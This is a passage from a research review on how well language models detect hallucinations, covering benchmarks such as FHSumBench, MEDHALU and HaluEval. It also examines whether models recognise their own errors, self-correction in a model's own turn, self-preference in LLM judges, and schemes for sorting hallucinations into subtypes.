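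Gogoulou and colleagues also tested a much smaller model, a classifier trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.90 on English paraphrases and 0.92 on Swedish ones, above the average score of every language model they tested. In three of the four translation directions, at least one language model beat it, possibly because the classifier had to compare sentences in different languages. A general language model is therefore not always the best tool when the evidence is a single sentence.

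### Statements that are true but unsupported

A news summary can contain something true that the article never mentioned. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice this, using a test set called FHSumBench. The set consists of correct summaries, some with a description added after a name. After "Belfast", for instance, the added description is either "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but absent from the article, or "a city in America", which is false. Of the 1,336 summaries, 501 have a true addition, 410 have a false one and 425 have none. Both kinds of addition count as hallucinations, so 68% of the summaries are hallucinated.

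The judge is given the article and the summary, and labels the summary as faithful or unfaithful to the article and as factually correct or incorrect. The two labels place each summary in one of the three groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that GPT-4o (2024) placed correctly under different prompts. Random guessing would place about a third of each group correctly.

| What GPT-4o received | True addition | False addition | No addition |
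|---|---|---|---|
| Article and summary only | 41 | 95 | 51 |
| Three worked examples as well | 47 | 89 | 48 |
| An instruction to think step by step | 22 | 94 | 73 |
| Background facts about the names | 25 | 97 | 68 |
| Passages found by searching the article and background facts together | 48 | 83 | 48 |
| Passages from the article first, then background facts to fill gaps | 44 | 83 | 65 |

GPT-4o almost always recognised a false addition and usually got a true one wrong. It also flagged about half of the clean summaries under the plainest prompt. The different prompts mostly moved its errors from one group to another, and the average of the three columns stays between 59% and 64% throughout. (The published averages for the first three prompts are lower because they seem to include a fourth, empty group. GPT-4o's reported average recall of 0.465 is exactly three-quarters of the average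 of its three scores.)

To find out why true additions led to errors, Qi and colleagues read 30 of the errors GPT-4o made on them when told to reason step by step. In 19, the model called the summary faithful, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the addition came from the article. One summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the article did not. The model identified the phrase, reasoned that it was correct and unimportant to the story, and called the summary faithful. Without the instruction to reason, it had at least marked the same summary as unfaithful.

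Larger models did not solve the problem. Among the Qwen2.5 models, detection with plain prompting improved greatly between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but very little after that. The 72-billion-parameter model recognised 18% of the true additions (true statements that the article doesn't support), compared with 34% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues suspect that larger models, because of their greater knowledge, are more inclined to accept a true statement without checking the article.

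### Medical answers

Many real questions come with no document to check the answer against, so the detector has to know the subject. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues) used 2,077 health questions from three collections. HealthQA has questions that medical experts wrote from health articles, LiveQA has long questions from the public, and MedicationQA has public questions about drugs. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and was told to include a hallucination in 1,539 of them (74%). The study appeared in 2026, but its detectors are all from 2023.

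Agarwal and colleagues also hired 30 people with medical degrees and 30 with no medical background, and each group judged a sample of 500 answers. Each cell below lists macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers, followed by balanced accuracy.

| Judge | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
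| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.64 |
| Lay people | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.61 |
| Medical experts | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Flag everything | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.50 |

The experts did best on all three collections, though only slightly on LiveQA. GPT-4 did about as well as lay people overall, but worse on HealthQA. Its plain accuracy there was 57%, whereas flagging every answer as containing a hallucination would have been right 75% of the time.

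The experts said they had checked answers against medical websites such as that of Britain's National Health Service, while the models were given only the question and the answer. The models' prompt also defined one type of hallucination as a departure from the correct answer, but did not include that answer. The gap between experts and models therefore reflects differences in both medical knowledge and access to evidence.

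The reference labels are also in some doubt. Agarwal and colleagues report that the experts agreed almost perfectly with the intended labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. That is hard to reconcile with the experts' accuracy of 59% to 81% at detecting hallucinations.

GPT-4 was best at detecting answers that contradicted themselves, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 on HealthQA. It scored 0.65 on answers that contradicted medical facts and 0.61 on answers that strayed from the question. The model can find a self-contradiction from the answer alone, without medical knowledge.

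Agarwal and colleagues then added an expert's explanation of their verdict to the prompt. They present this as a way to improve detection, and GPT-4's macro-F1 rose by five to seven points on each collection. But on HealthQA its balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63. The published scores imply that without the explanations, GPT-4 caught about 47% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 87% of the sound ones. With them, it caught nearly all of the hallucinated answers but accepted only about a quarter of the sound ones. Most of the macro-F1 gain on HealthQA therefore came from flagging more answers in a set where three-quarters were hallucinated. On MedicationQA detection did improve, since GPT-4 caught more hallucinated answers and accepted about as many sound ones as before.

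### What improves detection

Evidence helps most when the model lacks the fact it needs. In HaluEval, adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised ChatGPT's accuracy in judging answers from 62.6% to 76.8%. Its accuracy on dialogue replies rose only from 72.4% to 73.8%, and Li and colleagues suggest that the usual errors in those replies are harder to check by looking something up. The newer models in Kumar and colleagues' tests also did better when they could see the source document.

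The evidence also has to match the question. In FHSumBench, giving GPT-4o background facts about the names in a summary lowered its success on true additions, which are correct statements that the article doesn't contain, from 41% to 25%. Those facts would have confirmed that Belfast is in the United Kingdom, but GPT-4o was supposed to notice that the article didn't say so. When it checked the article first and then looked for missing facts, it correctly judged 11 of the 19 summaries it had wrongly called clean in the step-by-step runs.

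Retrieval can also find nothing or return outdated information. Wikidata, a public database of facts, had entries for only 35.9% of the names in the FHSumBench summaries. Qi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write the background facts, and 94% of a sample of 50 were accurate. One of the errors, for a 2016 article, described Donald Trump as a president who served from 2017 to 2021. A judge that trusted this description could have flagged a summary that was correct when it was written.

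Worked examples mainly help weaker models understand the task. With three examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 12% to 28% on true additions and from 28% to 45% on false ones, but fell from 80% to 72% on clean summaries. The same examples barely changed GPT-4o's average score. A model that already understands what counts as a hallucination has less to learn from three examples, and the examples can't provide facts about the next text it has to judge.

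Step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects. It raised ChatGPT's accuracy on HaluEval summaries from 58.5% to 61.2%, but lowered it on answers from 62.6% to 59.6%. Li and colleagues argue that a model can use logic to find a contradiction between an article and its summary, but has nothing to reason from when it is given a bare answer and doesn't know the fact. FHSumBench shows that reasoning can also fail when the model finds the unsupported phrase but then argues itself into accepting it. Both studies used models that reason at length only when asked, so their results may not apply to newer models that do so by default.

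In Kumar and colleagues' tests on HaluEval, giving a model the correct answer helped even more than giving it background knowledge, partly because it could simply match the text against the answer. Seeing the correct answer does not help if the model can't tell which answer is correct. When Li and colleagues showed ChatGPT the correct and hallucinated versions together and asked it to tell them apart, its accuracy fell to about 49% on both answers and summaries, no better than chance. They think the two versions were too similar. Gogoulou and colleagues' models did far better at a comparable choice, but those models were newer and had a single sentence to check against.

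The main alternative to a better prompt is to train a detector. *OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on the outputs of open models across 17 data sets, including question answering, summaries, mathematics and code. GPT-4o-mini labelled each output by comparing it with reference answers. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, Li and colleagues found that SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.81 for question answering and 0.93 for software tool use. Asking the model whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.72 and 0.63, respectively. On summaries, no detector exceeded 0.68.

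Detectors that used activations did not always do better than those that used only text, however. On outputs from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, they averaged 0.659, while the text-only detectors averaged 0.661. The trained detectors had also learned from other examples in the data sets used to test them, so their scores don't show how well they would do on unfamiliar data.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* compares ways to detect hallucinations in long answers without a reference text. Training a model for the task worked better than prompting it or reading its activations. The probabilities the model gave its own words were not enough to reliably beat guessing.

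### Surface cues in injected errors

A detector might do well on injected errors by noticing how they are written. HaluEval's instructions allowed a hallucinated answer to be about five words longer than the correct one, which can be a single word, such as "Conservative". *Judging by the Cover* uses a simple classifier to measure such superficial differences between right and wrong answers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering part, mainly because of answer length. It reached 0.821 on MedHallu (not MEDHALU, a different benchmark) and 0.715 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

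*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) advises researchers not to use HaluEval or the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. A simple decision tree could get 79.6% of that version of TruthfulQA right without seeing the questions.

This objection is much stronger against trained detectors than against prompted ones. A trained detector can learn from thousands of labelled examples that longer answers are usually wrong. That would explain why the Amazon team's trained Mistral-7B beat the prompted judge on HaluEval but not on TRIVIA+. A detector prompted without examples can't learn this rule. ChatGPT classified only 62.6% of HaluEval's answers correctly, even though length alone separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so it wasn't using length in that way. GPT-4 also did poorly on MEDHALU, whose errors are injected too.

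Prompted detectors can still pick up cues. Worked examples in the prompt could reveal a difference in length between texts with and without hallucinations, and an injected phrase can look odd on its own. Every addition in FHSumBench is a short description right after a name, and Qi and colleagues warn that a model could be trained to recognise that pattern.

Models seem to detect natural errors less well than injected ones, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the drop comes from surface cues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower F1 on three sets of natural errors than on HaluEval, but those sets also had longer sources and lower base rates. Qi and colleagues also tested their judges on natural errors, in summaries by older systems that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. GPT-4o correctly identified 84% of the false statements in those summaries, compared with 95% of the injected ones. Llama-3-8B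 did better on natural errors, identifying 36% of them compared with 28% of injected ones. Every summary in that set contains an error, so the test couldn't measure how often either model raises false alarms. A proper test would keep the task, source length and base rate the same and vary only where the errors came from.

Removing every surface difference from a test set would not make it realistic either. Length, for example, can be a legitimate warning sign in ordinary use, because a longer answer makes more claims and has more chances to be wrong. *Judging by the Cover* includes a method for reducing surface differences that deletes pairs of answers until the paper's classifier is close to chance, which leaves 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs.

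## Whether models can recognise their own hallucinations

Researchers use the phrase "detecting its own hallucinations" for at least four procedures. Suppose a model has told a user that Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox, when it is the polar bear.

- The user can ask, in the same conversation, whether the answer is right. The model then has its own earlier reply in front of it, in its own turn.
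- Someone can paste the question and answer into a new conversation without naming the author. The model then judges the text as it would anyone else's.
- The model can state how confident it is, either before it answers, with the answer, or afterwards.
- Someone can ask the original question several times and compare the answers. If some are "polar bear" and some "Arctic fox", at least one is wrong, and the model never had to judge anything.

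An error can pass one of these checks and fail another. If a model answers "Arctic fox" every time, comparing its samples won't reveal the error, but the model might still reject that answer when shown it in a new conversation.

### The argument from shared knowledge

There is a simple argument that none of these checks should work. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, give a short version of it: a model's stored knowledge determines what it is likely to write, so its errors should look right to it. The argument needs three premises:

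1. An error reflects what the model has stored. Either it lacks the fact or it has learned a false one.
2. When the model judges the text, it relies on the same stored knowledge.
3. Judging uses that knowledge in the same way as writing, so it can't bring up anything that writing didn't.

The second premise holds as long as the model gets no new evidence. It fails if the model is given a source document or search results, which is why Kumar and colleagues' judges did so much better when they had the document.

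The third premise is doubtful because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A model has to find the right answer among all the possible ones, but it can reject a wrong answer just by noticing that something doesn't fit. A person who can't remember the capital of Australia can still rule out Vienna. The finished answer can also contain information that wasn't available before the model wrote it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* traces signs of truth or error in models' internal activations both to the flow of information from the question to the answer and to the answer on its own. However, this doesn't show that a model uses those signs when asked to judge an answer.

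### Falsehoods written on request

Kadotani and colleagues tested whether models could spot false sentences that they had written themselves. They began with sentences that each express a known fact. The model paraphrased each sentence, then changed one key term in the paraphrase to make it false but plausible. For example, it changed the musician Paul Mounsey's country of origin from Scotland to Ireland. This produced 26,803 true and 26,803 false sentences. In a manual check of 100 of each, 99% were true or false as intended.

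The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, using a new prompt with ten worked examples but no source text. In one version it answered directly, and in the other it first went through the sentence part by part, recalling relevant information about each. All figures below are percentages.

| Model and prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
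| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), direct | 21.9 | 85.1 | 34.9 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 58.2 | 83.8 | 68.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023), direct | 23.3 | 86.8 | 36.8 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 58.4 | 84.9 | 69.2 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024), direct | 52.4 | 84.8 | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 68.5 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Always answering "yes" | 100 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

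(Llama judged a smaller sample, and its accuracies are slightly lower than its precision and recall imply for a balanced set.)

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 was barely higher than the score for always answering "yes", but its accuracy was far higher. The published scores imply that reasoning raised the share of false sentences it caught by 36 points, while the share of true sentences it wrongly flagged rose from about 4% to 11%. Reasoning therefore improved its ability to tell false sentences from true ones, as well as making it flag more sentences. This is evidence against the third premise, because the model had the same stored knowledge under both prompts but used more of it when it reasoned.

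This is much weaker evidence that models can detect their own hallucinations, because the model wrote these falsehoods on request. It started from the true sentence and replaced a correct term with a wrong one, which it could do without being ignorant or mistaken about the fact.

Kadotani and colleagues reply that the model chose each false term according to its own probabilities, so the falsehoods should resemble its real errors. To test this, they blanked out the false term and had the model fill the gap. It picked the same false term in 3.17% of cases. The median number of possible answers per type of fact was 129, so they put the chance rate at 1/129, or 0.775%.

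The match rate is four times that chance rate, but about 97% of the falsehoods did not match what the model wrote in the gap. The chance rate is also too low a baseline, because it treats all 129 answers as equally likely. A model asked to name a country will often choose a well-known one, whether it is filling a gap or inventing a falsehood, so some matches would occur even if the falsehoods were unrelated to its real errors. A better baseline would be how often its answers match falsehoods that a different model wrote for the same sentences.

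Kadotani and colleagues found that detection varies by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step, caught over 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. They also sorted the sentences into 20 groups by how often people viewed the Wikipedia pages for the things mentioned. Recall tended to be higher in the more popular groups, with a rank correlation of 0.574. They conclude that a model can detect hallucinations if it has enough knowledge and reasons step by step. That is plausible, but page views are only a rough guide to what a model knows, and the popular groups may also have contained easier kinds of fact.

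### Errors a model makes despite knowing the answer

The first premise fails if a model can get wrong a fact it has learned. To test this, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, first asked three open models from 2024 (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) each trivia question six times with a neutral prompt. They concluded that a model knew the answer if it appeared all six times and didn't know it if it never appeared. They left out the questions in between.

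They then repeated the known questions with different prompts. When the prompt simply asked for factual and precise answers, the models got 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong. The most extreme prompt began with three other questions answered incorrectly, and the error rate rose to between 11% and 24%. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "polar bear" to the neutral prompt and "Arctic fox" to the prompt that asked it to be factual.

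The changed prompts induced these errors, so the percentages don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. The errors do show that what a model writes depends on small changes in wording as well as on its stored knowledge.

Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, question set and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on unknown ones. The experiment tested correction and did not require the models to flag errors. But asking again with a different prompt can expose an error if the new answer differs from the old one, which should happen far more often when the model knows the fact.

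In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction but count only confident errors as hallucinations. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in several paraphrases, with different instructions and settings but no added hints. If the model then answers correctly at least once, they call the error a semantic illusion. If it never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they call the result expressed uncertainty and don't count it as a hallucination.

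They applied this to wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B (2024 and 2025) to factual questions with no source text.

| Instructions used in re-asking | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One version also allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives at least one correct answer across all the attempts, even by a lucky guess. The first column is therefore not the share of errors on questions the model could answer reliably. Gemma answered a median of only 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, whereas Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six. Trying more paraphrases can also reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

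The second row shows that models express some doubt about many of their errors from missing knowledge when they are allowed to. Again, a single doubtful reply is enough to count, so these models would not necessarily admit doubt every time.

Kim and colleagues also tested existing detectors on each type of error. When "I don't know" was allowed, the seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the confabulations, 36% of the semantic illusions and 31% of the wrong answers in the expressed-uncertainty group. The gap between confabulations and the other types is uncertain, because confabulations made up only 4% of the errors and the detectors' results varied widely. With answer-only instructions, the same detectors missed about as many semantic illusions (36%) as confabulations (34%).

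The difference was much clearer in correction, where these methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Detectors that relied on words of doubt in the model's output worked best on expressed uncertainty and worst on confabulations, which contain no such words. Detectors that used internal activations did better on confabulations.

An error can be detectable even when the model lacks the relevant fact. A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, and comparing its answers to the same question will reveal this. The hardest errors to detect are wrong answers that the model gives every time.

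### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns when it has to predict its own errors. They trained ten small open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The models saw only the question and the options, and did no step-by-step reasoning.

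For each question, accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option, whether or not it was correct. With $M$ options and probabilities $p$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

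Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives a probability of 97% to one and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is correct and 0.01 if another option is. Consistency is the same in both cases, so a model that estimates its accuracy from consistency will be equally confident in both.

Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on the test topics. Part of this difference may come from the method, because the predictions after training came from a classifier applied to the model's activations, not from the model's words.

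When the test questions differed from the training questions, the models' predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical topics it had not trained on, predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions went back to following consistency.

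Yax and colleagues suggest that on questions near the training data, the models had learned how well they do on particular topics, as an outside observer could, while on other questions they relied on how settled their own answer was. This works well when a model is usually right, because its settled answers are then mostly correct, but it fails on consistent errors, which most need catching. On many of the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B reliably picked the same wrong option, so its real accuracy was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options.

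Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, found the same weakness when models had to choose between two answers. They asked a model each question ten times. They called the model confident if all ten answers agreed, and uncertain if no answer appeared five or more times. They then asked it to choose between its own wrong answer and the correct one. A model guessing at random would pick the wrong answer half the time.

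| Model (all 2024) | Chose its own wrong answer when confident | When uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 47% |

When the models were confident, they usually kept their choice even when shown the correct answer. This is the best evidence here for the argument from shared knowledge, but it applies only to errors that a model repeats. When the models were uncertain, they did no better than chance, so checking was no easier than writing in those cases either. However, comparing the ten samples would have revealed those errors.

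In a second task, which added "I don't know" as an option, Zhang and colleagues also report that models struggle to identify their own overconfident errors. This result is hard to interpret because a confident error counted as identified only if the model chose its wrong answer again, so a model that switched to the right answer scored zero. Gemma-2-2B chose its wrong answer again for at most 24% of its confident errors on two ordinary question sets, compared with 86% in the two-option task. The extra option may explain part of that difference. Zhang and colleagues' trained method, BAFH, is much better at separating confident from uncertain errors, but it first looks up outside evidence to decide whether the answer is wrong.

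Stated confidence can still be useful. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had models from two families answer 100 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. After correcting mistakes in the reference answers, the researchers found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Agreement between an answer and three further samples was a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. One model made only nine errors and the other eight, so these figures are imprecise.

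In four of the nine errors and two of the eight, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer, so comparing samples would not have caught them. Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. Across equivalent prompts about the same fixed answers, the confidence scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

### Whose turn the error is in

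A model can sometimes recognise an error but still leave it uncorrected in its own reply. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, then let the model continue. The questions ranged from simple sums to long mathematical solutions. Every case contained an error, and Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer.

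| Type of problem | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The table gives averages for 14 open models from 2024 and 2025 that were not reasoning at length. Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop in correct answers when the error is moved from the user's message to the model's own turn. It averaged 64.5% across these models. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had a smaller blind spot of 41.4%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and a few did better when the error was in their own turn.

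In Tsui's tests, models corrected errors in their own output less often than the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so missing knowledge can't explain most of it. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its gap by 76%.

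However, the models had not written most of these errors. Tsui placed them in the model's turn and therefore claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. The two conditions also differ because an error in the user's message gives the model something to respond to, whereas the model is free to stop after an error in its own turn. Neither condition includes an explicit question about whether the text is correct.

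A smaller test used errors that the models had made themselves. Even when Tsui moved these errors from the model's reply into the user's message, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. On factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of its errors and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3%. The rate in the model's own turn was necessarily zero, because the test included only errors the model had left uncorrected there. Some of the corrections may therefore result from a second attempt.

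*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a text in a separate session, partly because this might avoid the blind spot, but it does not measure the blind spot directly. A new session might help these small models correct errors when they already have the relevant knowledge, but it would not supply facts they lack.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to text they had actually written. Each draft broke a simple formatting or wording rule, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem. The model that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, and a different model in a new conversation could each accept or reject the edit. Across 85 drafts by four models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits and the other models rejected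 20.4%, a 5.1-point difference that could be due to chance.

The result gives no sign that authors defend their own mistakes, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The comparison also changed both the model and the conversation. Authors' rejection rates were between 14% and 18% for all four models, but outside judges' rates ranged from 9% to 44%, so much of the difference between authors and outsiders depended on which outsider judged the draft. The task was easier than finding a hallucination, because the researchers had already found the fault and proposed a fix.

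### Self-preference

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. A model that overrates its own text may also be less likely to flag hallucinations in it. But a model may rate its text highly because the text is good, in which case other judges should score it highly too.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 sentences from the same list of 200 as ingredients for a story. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated the resulting sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

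Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average ratings than other models' sets. Most of this came from differences in the sets' quality and in how strict the judges were. Chae and colleagues adjusted for both and left out two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every quality they rated. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero.

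They then added labels, some of them false. They paired each judge's own sets with sets by others that the judge had rated about equally. Each set appeared once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model".

| Who really chose the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

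The "own" label raised the average rating by about 0.4 points regardless of who had actually made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under it. The scores within each column are nearly identical partly because of the matching, so this second experiment is evidence about the effect of labels, not about blind self-preference.

A judge that isn't told who wrote a text may not treat its own text differently. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found that models were not generally better at detecting machine-written text when they had written it themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models did significantly better on their own text than on text by models of the same generation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two others did significantly worse.

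These results suggest that a label could bias any test of self-detection, but they don't show how much it would affect tests on hallucinations. Story ingredients have no correct answer, so a label could influence their ratings more than it would influence a judgement about a false date. Guey and Bougault found almost no difference when they told two models who had written a draft. The models accepted 44.3% of good edits when told they had written it themselves and 43.5% when told another AI had. That pilot was small, and many of the rejected edits repeated one another.

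### Separating the author from the text

Models also miss many errors in other models' text, as Ren and colleagues found with real chats, so a low score on a model's own errors doesn't by itself show that it is worse at finding them than those of other models. A comparison has to account for differences in how well models detect errors and in how hard each model's errors are to find.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained a detector on the activations of each of five models, then tested every detector on text from the other models. Detectors built on larger models did better throughout, and all the detectors did better on text from smaller models. This may be because larger models write correct statements that smaller ones lack the knowledge to verify. The same problem arises when prompted judges, rather than trained detectors, read text by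 different writers.

An invented example shows how this can look like blindness to one's own errors. A strong and a weak model each judge errors by both, with these recall rates:

| Judge | Strong model's errors | Weak model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 60% | 80% |
| Weak model | 40% | 60% |

The strong model catches fewer of its own errors than of the weak model's, and the weak model catches more of its own. But both find the strong model's errors harder by exactly 20 points. If $R_{ij}$ is the recall of judge $i$ on writer $j$'s errors, with 1 for the strong model and 2 for the weak one, the average effect of judging one's own text is

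$$\frac{(R_{11} - R_{12}) + (R_{22} - R_{21})}{2} = \frac{-20 + 20}{2} = 0$$

If each model caught only 50% of its own errors and the other two figures stayed the same, the effect would be −10 points, which would be evidence of a handicap. False alarms on sound text need the same calculation, because a judge could catch more errors just by flagging more text.

Even if a model really is worse at detecting its own errors, that would not show why it missed them. It might rely on the same false information when judging as when writing, or it might treat the text differently because it identifies itself as the author. Separating these explanations requires keeping the judge, the text and the evidence the same and changing only the claimed author, as Chae and colleagues did in their labelled ratings. To measure the effect of the original conversation, the same model should judge the same text in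 that conversation and in a new one, with the same question each time. Guey and Bougault used a different model as the judge in the new conversation, so they could not separate the effect of changing the conversation from the effect of changing the model.

None of these experiments combines all of this with natural hallucinations, so it is still unknown whether models are worse at recognising their own errors, and by how much.

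## What counts as a subtype of hallucination

Researchers sort hallucinations into subtypes in at least three ways. One is by how the text relates to the evidence, which may contradict a statement or just fail to support it. Another is by the form of the error, such as a wrong name, number, date or relation, or faulty reasoning. A third is by cause, for example whether the model lacked a fact or had it but failed to use it.

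All three questions apply to every error. If a reply says that the Harrow Street Library opened in 1921 and the passage gives 1912, the reply contradicts the passage, the error is a wrong date, and the cause may be that the model swapped two digits. A list of subtypes that mixes the three questions will therefore often have two correct labels for one error. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tests AI tools on questions about documents, avoids some of this by giving each error a category, such as a wrong number, and a separate grade for severity. But some errors fitted none of the categories, and the author had to add new ones.

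### Four widely used lists

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) classifies hallucinations mainly by how they relate to the evidence. Six models from 2023 wrote nearly 18,000 answers, summaries and business descriptions from supplied material. Labellers then marked the exact words at fault and gave each error one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly contradicts the source and is easy to check | A restaurant takes no reservations, but the description says it does |
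| Subtle conflict | Departs from the source in a way that changes the meaning | "Disparaging" trademarks become "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | Adds details that the source doesn't support | A restaurant offers takeaway, and the description adds delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inference, an opinion or a common assumption | A recipe's "onions" become "cooked onions" |

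Evident and subtle hallucinations are hard to distinguish. In another example from Niu and colleagues, a customer praised a bar's happy hour, and the model wrote that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. They call this addition subtle, although it is more specific than the one about delivery, which they call evident.

When a business record left a field empty and the model wrote "no", the labellers marked the answer as evident baseless information, because an empty field means the answer is unknown. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 errors in GPT-4's business descriptions.

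*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) labels whole sentences by checking them against encyclopedia articles. A sentence gets "no hallucination" if it agrees with the reference, "contradictory" if it conflicts with it, and "unverifiable" if nothing in the reference supports it. The fourth label, "no fact", is for sentences with nothing to check, such as "I hope my reply is helpful."

The FAVA list, named after a detector, sorts hallucinations mostly by the form of the error. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as a factual error or unverified statement, judged against documents from the web. The paper illustrates the list's six types with sentences about the footballer Lionel Messi.

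| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One wrong item, and replacing it makes the sentence true | Messi was born on June 12 (it was June 24) |
| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) |
| Contradictory | The evidence contradicts the whole sentence, and no small edit can fix it | Messi was never captain of Argentina |
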